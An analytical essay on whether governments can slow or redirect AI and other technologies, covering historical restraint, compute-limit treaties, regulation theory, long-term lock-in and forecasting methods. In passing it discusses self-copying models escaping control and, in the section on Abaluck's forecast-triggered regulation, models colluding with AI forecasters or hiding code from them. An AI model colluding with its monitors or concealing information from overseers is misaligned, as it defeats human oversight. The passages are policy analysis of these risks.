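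Whether limiting a technology's spread is enough depends on the danger. Limiting nuclear weapons to ten countries is a partial success because each additional country would add to the risk. If a single dangerous AI system could cause a global disaster, as AI Impacts thinks possible, limiting such systems to ten owners would be a failure.

### The cases that nobody counts

Even a careful comparison of cases does not show how often restraint works, because successful restraint is less likely to be remembered. A weapon that nobody built may be mentioned only briefly in an archive, without the weapons, museums and books that an arms race leaves behind.

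Suppose governments made 100 serious attempts to restrain a technology and 40 succeeded. If historians remember 80% of the failures and 25% of the successes, they will know of 48 failures and 10 successes, and the success rate will look like 17% instead of 40%.

A researcher who corrects for this by searching for successes creates the opposite problem. Maas's list contains only technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, so every case on it is some kind of success. The list is good evidence that restraint is possible, but any success rate calculated from its 160 cases would be a guess, because nobody has made a matching list of failed attempts. The three cases that AI Impacts investigated have the same limitation.

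The remedy is to choose cases before knowing how they ended. A researcher could take every technology that a national parliament debated banning in a given decade, or every weapon that diplomats proposed to prohibit, and then find out what happened to each. This sample would include failures and forgotten successes, but it would miss technologies that people dropped before anyone proposed a ban.

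Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to such a list, because historians have looked for all of them, including those that governments abandoned. If about ten of the 31 to 38 countries on Maas's count have the bomb today, between 68% and 74% do not. That is a usable base rate for whether a country that considers a dangerous weapon will end up without it, but not for whether the world can prevent the weapon altogether. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to prevent the bomb before the war by persuading his colleagues to keep their research on splitting the atom secret, but the first one exploded in 1945.

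## Finding who could change the direction and how long they have

The fifth step is to find who could change a technology's direction and how long they have. The people who could act most easily often don't yet know whether they should. When Szilárd asked his colleagues for secrecy, nobody knew whether an atomic bomb would work. By the time of the Baruch Plan in 1946, it was clear that it worked, but the United States already had the bomb.

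### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980. People can control a technology while it is young, but they then know too little about its harms to justify the effort. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the rest of his argument: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The same problem appears in Arthur's model, where reversing a lead is easiest at the start, when people know least about which technology deserves help.

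*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews about four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma real but often less severe than it sounds. Regulators can foresee some harms before they fully understand a new technology because the harms are familiar, as when a new factory process gives off a pollutant that chemists already know. People can also build in caution without being able to calculate the exact risk, as they did with airliners and nuclear plants. Researchers have sometimes stopped early too. In the 1970s biologists paused work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had assessed the danger, and then resumed under stricter laboratory rules.

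Regulators have done worse when nobody knew how a harm came about, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They have also struggled when the harm depended on how people used a technology, or when one name covered many different technologies, as the article says "AI" does. A rule for "AI" could easily be too strict for a program that sorts photographs and too loose for one that writes computer viruses.

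Some of AI's dangers are familiar. Hacking is an old problem, so a developer can test a new model's hacking ability before release. People have much less experience to help them predict what an AI system that does AI research by itself would do.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. He preferred options with low fixed costs, and many small units to a few huge ones. He also warned of a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners who feared shortages built extra power stations, people responded by using more electricity, and the high demand forecasts came true. Companies that build AI data centres ahead of demand might start a similar circle, because they will then need to find uses for them.

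### Who could act on AI, and what they have done

Developers can act fastest, because they decide what to train and release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to use it first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

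On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems check each request and send those about hacking, and most about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company went from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing such a model publicly in under three months.

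Anthropic's restriction therefore delayed general access by only about two months, but it gave defenders the model before potential attackers. It also allowed time for safeguards, which changed the form in which the public got the model. The value of the defenders' head start depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws found had been repaired before the public release.

Chip makers have a different kind of power, since they could refuse some customers or build chips that report their location. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett of Mechanize) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that only a handful of companies supply the factories' memory and machines. So far governments have made the main decisions about who may buy the chips, through export controls, and Barnett wants them to require location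 reporting too.

Governments can move quickly against a company on their own territory. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. On 30 June it announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

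The order shows that a government can stop the use of a leading model within hours. It lasted 18 days and covered two models that Anthropic had already trained, so it is evidence that a government can delay the technology but not that it can redirect it.

Countries acting together have moved more slowly. In November 2026 a group of countries and companies signed a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global framework to manage the risks of AI. Unlike the American order, neither step can stop a company from training or releasing a model.

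So far, only companies and governments have acted. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not saying how to identify the other people a technology affects, or how to give them any influence. That gap remains for AI, since neither Anthropic's customers nor the companies whose software Mythos examined had a formal say in when Mythos became public.

### How governments could lose the option of restraint

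A government might decide that AI is too dangerous to develop further when it can no longer do anything about it. Barnett tries to work out how that could happen. He starts from a plan he co-wrote, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. Countries would track new chips, move AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. People could keep using existing models.

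The plan limits training because detecting training is much easier than detecting the use of a trained model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can then run it. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted.

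Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken such a plan, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | The compute needed for training keeps falling; a new method needs far less of it; a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model; such a model gets out; a model that can copy and run itself gets out |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chips; training spread over many small sites becomes practical; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics shifts, for example through a war between the United States and China |
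| Reversible | People evade the monitoring, or countries stop trusting it; AI companies gain political influence; countries refuse inspections; countries won't punish violations |

Three of the four reversible developments are political. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, the obstacle most people would point to today. Barnett's ratings place this obstacle among the easiest to undo. American and Soviet leaders accepted inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But the technical conditions for an agreement may be gone by the time the politics changes, because people can't unlearn a more efficient way to train a model.

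Monitoring can fail even if no one evades it. Governments that merely suspect a rival could do so may demand more intrusive inspections or insist that the rival switch off its chips altogether. A shutdown would also deprive countries of existing AI, which makes an agreement much harder to accept.

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and he gives no probabilities. He also defines a dangerous model very broadly, as any model that could greatly help to develop a directly harmful one, or that somebody could modify to do so. METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that current models may be close to meeting this definition. If they already meet it, the plan is wrong to assume that people can safely keep using existing models, and one of the "almost impossible" developments has already happened.

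Barnett argues that his analysis matters even to people who don't want to halt AI, because a government needs much the same ability to monitor chips whether it wants to stop AI, slow it or steer it. This is true if the government steers by controlling large training runs, but less true if it changes prices and lets firms decide what to research, as governments did when they redirected car engines.

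His advice to keep chips concentrated also conflicts with other goals. Collingridge preferred many small units because mistakes with them do less damage. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries so that no small group can use AI to seize power. Someone who fears a rogue AI more than a dictator will still prefer a few large sites.

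### How much time falling training needs leave

The best-measured of Barnett's developments is the fall in training needs. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, and he cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of *f* each year, the time it takes to go from *N* chips to *n* chips is

years = ln(*N*/*n*) / ln(*f*)

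Suppose that some dangerous ability needs 100,000 chips today, and that governments can reliably find any group of more than 1,000.

| Yearly fall in needs | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Years until 1 chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Inspectors could respond by looking for smaller groups of chips, but each tenfold reduction in the size they can detect gives them only 2.1 more years at the slowest rate and about 7 more months at the fastest. They would also have to search many more places each time.

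The range is wide partly because people count different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training methods improve about threefold each year. They also quote an informal estimate by Anthropic that better ways of using a trained model, such as giving it tools, contribute another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 9, close to the middle row.

Faster chips would shorten the time governments have, since fewer chips would do the same work. If chips doubled in speed every two years, the 4.2 years in the table would become 3.2. Slower growth in the industry's computing power would probably lengthen the time, because researchers need computing power to discover and test better training methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this growth to run into limits within a decade, and suppose that training methods might then improve about 1,000-fold over ten years, or twofold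 each year. That rate would give governments 6.6 years. An agreement that limited research might lengthen the time further.

Governments have rarely agreed on anything this difficult in that time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the first atomic bomb. Even if countries took only a year to agree, the 100,000 chips in the example would have fallen to about 33,000 at the slowest rate and 1,700 at the fastest.

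Barnett concedes that nobody can say exactly when restraint will stop being possible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He concludes that governments should act early and recommends steps he thinks would impose little burden, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do. But the argument that governments should act early because the danger may be invisible would justify precautions against almost any technology. Whether it is a good argument here depends on how much people could learn by waiting and what they would lose by it.

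### What waiting is worth

Suppose a technology that nobody can undo has a 70% chance of producing a benefit of 10 units and a 30% chance of producing a loss of 15. Going ahead now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 units on average, so it looks worthwhile.

If waiting a year would reveal which kind of technology it is, people would go ahead only if it was good. They would have a 70% chance of gaining 10 units and a 30% chance of gaining nothing, for an expected gain of 7. Benefits that arrive a year late are worth less, so multiplying by 0.9 reduces this to 6.3. Waiting is worth 3.8 units more than going ahead now, even though that is also a good bet.

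Waiting is still the better choice if there is only a 10% chance that the year will reveal the truth. If people go ahead anyway when it doesn't, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2.5), or about 2.7, slightly more than the 2.5 from going ahead now. Going ahead now is better only if the chance of learning the truth is below about 6%.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that nobody can undo the decision. If people could stop a bad technology after losing 1 unit instead of 15, going ahead would be worth 6.7, and waiting would be a mistake. This is why the ratings in Barnett's table matter more than his list. A company can withdraw a rude chatbot but not a dangerous model that it has published for anyone to download.

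A developer's incentives may also differ from everyone else's. A developer that would bear all of the 15-unit loss would choose to wait, but one that would bear less than about 16% of it, because most of the harm would fall on other people, would do better by going ahead at once. Competition also encourages going ahead, since a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Speed limits that change with the news

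Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap on expansion for a firm like this. The regulator may know less than the firm about the dangers and may not know exactly how greedy or reckless the firm is.

In each period, the regulator sets the cap where it would choose to stop if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows then. If the firm knows nothing more, the regulator can do no better than its own plan. If the firm stops short of the cap, it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping later. Because the firm is more eager than the public, any news that makes the firm hesitate should make the public hesitate too. The cap therefore does at least as well as the regulator's own plan, whatever the firm knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy, including a tax, does better in the worst case.

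Their other theorem shows that, among the policies with the best worst case, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. A regulator that used taxes might want to change them after seeing how far the firm had gone, and a firm that expected this would adjust its behaviour to influence the next tax. The proof requires that the firm can choose only from a finite number of scales.

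These results hold under strong assumptions:

- There is one firm, and it can expand but never shrink the technology.
- The technology is either good or bad, and both sides start with the same estimate of the odds.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The firm is never more cautious than the public.
- The regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap.

Several of these fail for AI as a whole, which has many developers in more than one country. A national cap would bind only firms in that country, and the model leaves out rivals that could expand in their place. The model fits a single company under a single regulator much better. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limit, who should decide and how anyone would enforce it.

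Anthropic's handling of Mythos looked a little like a speed limit. The company gave access to about 50 partners in April and about 200 by June, then to everyone once it judged its safeguards good enough. But Anthropic chose its own limit, and the case for regulation rests on the firm caring less about harm than the public does. When the US government stepped in, it barred foreign users and then lifted the ban, instead of letting access expand gradually.

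Delay can give people time to make a technology safer, as well as to learn whether it is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit is still the best policy if a bad technology can become good over time but is harder to make safe the further it has spread.

### What delay costs

The example above allowed for delay by multiplying by 0.9, which treats a late benefit as nearly as good as an early one. That is reasonable for a faster computer but wrong for a medicine, because some patients will die before it arrives. Suppose a year's delay also caused a permanent loss of 2 units. Waiting would then be worth 4.3, still more than 2.5, but it would not be worthwhile if the loss exceeded 3.8.

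The benefits can be large. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made parts of its drug design work about ten times faster. It also reports that Fable 5 took one day to make a change throughout a payment company's 50 million lines of code, which would have taken a team more than two months. These are the company's own examples and probably among its best. The safeguards that made the release possible also block harmless questions, which affects biologists more than most users.

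Holding a model back from everyone could make people less safe. The partners in Project Glasswing needed Mythos to find the flaws in their software. If Anthropic had kept it to itself and another developer had released a similar model a few months later, attackers and defenders would have gotten that capability at the same time. Delaying public release but giving defenders early access avoids much of this risk.

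People can learn some things about a technology only by using it. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments had been premature, because later systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. A pause in 2023 would have prevented that learning. Their judgement relies on hindsight, though, and a good outcome does not show that the risk was small.

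The strongest argument for delay, despite its downsides, is that it would give people more time to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into about ten years, while people still think at the same speed. They point out that if the last century had happened ten times faster, the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

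MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast may be too high, but the argument doesn't depend on a factor of ten. If technology moved only three times faster, governments would have a third as long to react to each development. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI advisers to help people decide faster, and a delay would postpone those advisers too.

### Could a direction last for centuries?

How much effort a change of direction is worth also depends on how long the change would last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that some events this century could affect how good the future is for as long as civilisation lasts. He disagrees with the many people who think the effects of almost anything done today will "wash out" over the centuries as later events overwhelm them, except for human extinction, which nobody could reverse.

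His reasoning is that past changes had causes that technology could remove. Rulers die, they can't fully control what the next generation believes, and they can't make institutions follow their wishes after death. MacAskill describes several ways in which advanced AI might end these limits:

- A government could build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most mental work, and give it the goal of enforcing a constitution. It could store copies of the original and use them to check that later versions had not drifted.
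- Digital minds would not age, and medicine might greatly extend human lives, so the same individuals could hold power indefinitely.
- People could choose the values of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their children.
- People could alter their own minds so that they never changed certain beliefs.

Other developments would remove sources of disruption. A group that gained power over the whole world would have no foreign rivals. If defence became much easier than attack, existing powers could keep what they had. If people had already invented nearly everything they ever would, new inventions would no longer upset the order.

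A group could build permanent control in stages. It might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He uses "lock-in" to mean that the range of likely futures has narrowed greatly. Economists use the term more narrowly, for a situation in which a user would lose by switching alone.

Suppose the group has a 10% chance of losing power in each of these stages, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. It would have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly lose power eventually. Now suppose the chance of losing power halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The group would then have about an 81% chance of never losing power. So the objection that effects wash out holds unless the risk of losing power keeps shrinking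 fast enough.

MacAskill expects that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future might be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid burst of AI progress, will begin within ten years. Both figures are his own estimates, and no past case could test them because nobody has had the technologies involved.

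The historical evidence mostly points the other way. MacAskill accepts that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but thinks more advanced technology could make it permanent. A reader of his summary asks what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions had conflicting values. They might keep competing, and values would then keep changing much as species do. MacAskill would answer that one side might win outright or that strong defences would create a lasting stalemate, but he doesn't show that either is likely.

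His most familiar example is the United States Constitution, whose framers' liberal values have lasted about 250 years in a recognisable form. If the United States developed superintelligent AI first, and built those values into institutions that AI enforced, decisions made in 1787 could influence the very distant future. But people remember this constitution because it lasted. To estimate how often such attempts succeed, we would also have to count the constitutions that failed within a few years.

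## Putting a probability on a change of direction

The sixth step is to turn the earlier findings into a probability with a date. The claim that governments "could probably" slow AI down is too vague to check. But if someone gives a 9% chance of an agreement before 2029, along with dozens of similar forecasts, others can check how accurate those forecasts are.

### From past cases to a number

A forecaster estimating the chance that governments will redirect a technology by 2035 can split the question into three parts: whether a government makes a serious attempt, whether the attempt lasts, and whether it then changes the outcome or only its timing.

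Past cases are most useful for the second part. If they give a starting chance of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, the forecaster then adjusts for what keeps people on the present path and how easily they could get round a rule. If evasion was easy in 60% of the failures but only 30% of the successes, and would be easy this time, the odds halve to 1 to 6, or a chance of about 14%. Other features can change the odds in the same way, as long as they are independent. A technology that is easy to copy is usually easy to smuggle too, so counting both would lower the odds twice for much the same reason.

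If there is a 40% chance of an attempt, a 14% chance that an attempt holds, and an even chance that one that holds redirects the technology rather than delaying it, the chance of redirection is 0.40 × 0.14 × 0.50, or about 3%. This estimate covers only deliberate action by governments. Heat pushed chipmakers towards multicore processors, and translation researchers gave up statistical methods because neural networks worked better. A forecast of change from any cause has to include events like these.

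*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a longer chain of this kind to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. To account for deliberate slowing, these include a 70% chance that regulation will not derail progress and a 90% chance that AI itself will not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down.

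The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Leaving out the two factors for slowing raises the result only to 0.6%, so politics hardly affected the estimate. The 16% chance that running such AI would cost less than $25 an hour affected it much more.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives low odds. Even ten steps that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all succeeding. They warned against overlooking other routes to the same result, and against using a step's ordinary probability instead of its probability given the earlier steps. The second mistake is easy to make with treaties, because a government alarmed enough to sign one is more likely than most to enforce it. Their regulation factor covers only whether AI arrives by 2043, so a delay to 2044 counts the same as a permanent change.

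### Forecasts of a US–China agreement

Metaculus is a website that combines people's probability estimates for future events. In June 2026, the combined forecast from 144 people was a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit the development of the most advanced AI.

An older Metaculus question with a longer record, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), covers any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development.

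| Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| October 2025 | 16% | 25% | not shown |

The 2030 figure fell because less time remained before the deadline, not because forecasters grew more pessimistic. If they spread a 20% chance evenly over the 5.2 years between October 2024 and the deadline, about 16% is left for the last 4.2 years. The passing of time alone would have lowered the 2035 figure to 27% or 28%, so forecasters became only slightly more pessimistic about the longer term. The 16% chance by 2030 is also consistent with the newer 9% chance before 2029, since each amounts to about 4% a year.

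The wording of a question can change a forecast more than a year of news does. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a list of questions from 2025, shows the 16% figure, from 22 forecasters, beside a 26% chance that the two countries will have signed such a treaty by 2030, which they could do without ratifying it. In January 2025 the figure for signing was 35%, according to Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. The shorter time left before 2030 would have lowered that only to about 30%, but just 19 people had made forecasts, so a few new forecasters could account for the rest of the drop.

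Even a correct forecast about a treaty may not cover the most likely kind of agreement. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to deal with each other directly after an AI disaster that kills people.

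Similar problems arise with domestic rules. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The US order against Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that it did not count because the models were already public. In July, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* showed 820 forecasters giving a 21% chance to a US safety law or executive order during 2026. President Trump had already signed an order on testing AI models, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes its tests as voluntary.

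The probability depends most on the level of change. In June 2026, 59 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that the United States would pass a law before 2030 requiring cybersecurity around AI models. They evidently think changing how companies guard AI is much easier than limiting what those companies build.

### The 2023 workshop

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for an AI pause, held a two-day workshop on how policies might change the course of AI. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists took part, and on average five or six answered each question. Aldred (2023) reports the median answers in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* and warns readers not to treat them as authoritative.

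The most useful answers were conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some other event happens.

| Outcome | Without the event | With the event |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on computing power by 2025 | 10% with no moderate AI catastrophe | 30% after one |
| AI agents improve themselves | 90% with no API restrictions | 67% with them |
| AI agents improve themselves | 90% with at most one of API restrictions and model export controls | 60% with both |

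The API restrictions would stop a model from calling itself through the channel that other programs use to send it requests. The self-improvement involved changes to the software wrapped around a language model. Export controls would make it illegal for Americans to publish models above a certain level of ability. A "moderate catastrophe" meant any disaster that drew a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council, which is a low threshold.

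Workshop participants gave API restrictions only a 7% chance of being in place by 2027. If the restrictions really caused the 23-point difference, a campaign that raised their chance from 7% to 17% would make self-improvement 2.3 percentage points less likely. Aldred reports that participants were most optimistic about such restrictions and export controls.

Some of the figures don't fit together well. The workshop put the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 at 80%, which implies about a 33% chance by the start of 2025 if the risk is the same each year. Combined with the first pair of figures, that gives a 16% to 17% chance of limits on computing power by 2025, but the workshop's own estimate was 15% by 2027. Different people may have answered the two questions.

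The median forecast also gave a 50% chance that three leading laboratories would jointly commit to constrain AI development or deployment before 2027. In June 2025, 58 forecasters gave a similar commitment before 2026 only a 10% chance, according to Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023). They were forecasting two years later and with a shorter deadline, but the gap is still a reason for caution about medians from five or six people.

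### When a crisis brings the policy

The difference between two conditional forecasts, one if a policy is adopted and one if it is not, may not equal the policy's effect.

A crisis has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, governments adopt a policy 80% of the time, and otherwise 10% of the time. The chance of redirection is 10% with neither a crisis nor a policy, 30% with one of them and 50% with both. Out of 1,000 possible futures, this gives:

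| | Futures | Futures with redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis and policy | 160 | 80 |
| Policy without a crisis | 80 | 24 |
| Crisis without a policy | 40 | 12 |
| Neither | 720 | 72 |

Redirection happens in 104 of the 240 futures with the policy (43%) and in 84 of the 760 without it (11%). Both percentages are correct forecasts, but the policy accounts for only 20 points of the 32-point difference, and it adds those 20 points whether or not there is a crisis. The other 12 points arise because crises also make redirection more likely, and they occur in 67% of the futures with the policy but only 5% of those without it. The chance of redirection would be 34% if a government always adopted the policy, whether or not there was a crisis, and 14% if it never did.

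Crises do lead to new policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis. In 1963, nine months after the crisis, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline and limit nuclear tests. Measuring how much those agreements calmed the Cold War requires separating their effect from that of the fear that led to them.

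Real forecasts have the same problem. In 2022 a forecasting market implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it did not. A no-fly zone might have caused escalation, but Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* points out that declaring one might also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks. On Metaculus, 11 forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if not. They may have seen a ban as a sign of bad relations, whether or not the ban itself would make a treaty less likely.

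One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each combination of policy and crisis, which would show the 20-point effect directly. This works only for causes that the forecaster has thought of. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to work through but easy for software. Nobody has yet published a study of how well this works. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying the problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

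A comparison can also account for too much. If the policy would prevent some crises, a comparison that holds the crisis fixed leaves out that benefit.

The most reliable remedy is to choose the policy at random, which breaks its link with the crisis. Dynomight suggests doing this only occasionally. An organiser could roll a 20-sided die and decide by coin toss only if it came up 20. On any other roll, the organiser would refund all bets and decide freely, using the forecasts. This might suit research grants, but no government will decide on a treaty at random.

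### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. If experts predict a wave of Covid, governments may impose restrictions that prevent it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simple version in which the government acts only if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%. If it acts, there are few cases, and if it doesn't, there are many, so no forecast probability can be right.

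Their remedy is to forecast many cases if the government does nothing and few if it acts. This conditional forecast stays correct whatever the government does, provided it affects the outcome only through the government's decision. A forecast that AI is unstoppable may not meet this condition, because it can encourage companies to invest as well as discourage a government from acting. That investment makes AI harder to stop even if the government does act.

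The forecaster's incentives are a harder problem. Suppose a forecaster believes that a treaty has a 50% chance of redirecting AI, against 5% without one, and that a government will sign only if the forecasts show a large benefit. Someone will later score the forecast by the square of its error, so lower is better. If the forecaster reports these numbers honestly, the government signs and the expected score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives 5% for both cases, the government does not sign, the false forecast for the treaty is never tested, and the expected score is 0.0475.

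*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes this weakness in markets where a fixed rule turns forecasts into decisions. The solution is to leave every option some chance of selection and to give more weight to the scores of unlikely choices. If the government had a 10% chance of signing after a poor forecast, and the score in that case counted ten times, traders would no longer profit from giving the false number.

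### Other ways to go wrong

Some forecasters extrapolate a trend without asking what causes it. Asking how their forecast would change if the cause changed can reveal this. Moore's law relied on rapidly growing research spending, so a forecaster who would give the same figure if that growth were halved is only extrapolating. The trend-break test shows whether a trend has changed, but not what would change it.

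The slogan "AI is inevitable" should change a probability only if people say it more often when it is true, and Richard Seed said the same of human cloning in 1998. Specific reasons are more useful because anyone can check whether they still hold. *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, from Faster, Please!, describes its writer's long-held doubt that governments would do much to delay AI. The reasons included political polarisation in Washington, competition with China and the poor record of attempts to regulate social media. The title shows the writer reconsidering that doubt.

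A third mistake is to count any delay as success. In June 2025, 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that at least one of these companies would announce a pause in all training runs above a certain size before 2026. A company could meet that condition by pausing for a month and then carrying on as before. Another pair of forecasts put the date when AI could develop AI software at July 2028 if the United States restricted computing power before 2026, and April 2027 if it did not. These dates imply a 15-month delay but don't show whether a different kind of AI would have arrived. A better question would be about the world some years after the policy, such as whether accountants are still in charge of most accounting firms.

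### Using forecasts to trigger regulation

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation. He argues that tests of dangerous abilities may come too late, because a model might already have abilities that nobody has tested.

Under the proposal, a government agency, or an outside body working for it, builds several AI forecasters that can read but not change the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. Each one estimates the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the laboratory carries on as planned. If the combined figure passes a threshold, the laboratory pauses development for a human audit. It may resume once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Such forecasts could help a regulator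 set the changing speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

Each forecast needs precise terms. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The forecast is the chance that access to the model contributes substantially to an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029.

Abaluck admits several weak points:

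- The models under examination might collude with the AI forecasters. Abaluck suggests using several forecasters of different origins and not telling laboratories which ones.
- Laboratories, or their models, might hide information. Penalties could deter the companies, but Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code.
- The proposal sets no threshold. A 10% risk of extinction within a year would plainly call for action, but much smaller risks might too.
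- The forecasts give the risk of carrying on, but not how much any particular rule would reduce it. They can show that something is needed without showing what.

AI forecasters have improved since June, when Abaluck judged them about equal to the median member of the public. Alexander reported in November that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But the proposal depends on conditional questions about AI itself. About a year before Alexander's report, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander consulted thought it still trailed the best human forecasters on conditional questions. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

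The trigger would also make the most important forecasts impossible to check. These forecasts assume the laboratory continues, so if one passes the threshold and the laboratory pauses, nobody learns whether the alarm was justified. Low forecasts are hard to check too, because ten years without a disaster would happen 90% of the time if the yearly risk were 1%, and 60% of the time if it were 5%. Abaluck therefore wants to test the forecasters first on more frequent events, such as release dates and smaller security failures. Doing well on those would be some evidence of skill, but a forecaster could predict release dates well and still misjudge a pandemic.

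### Scoring and updating

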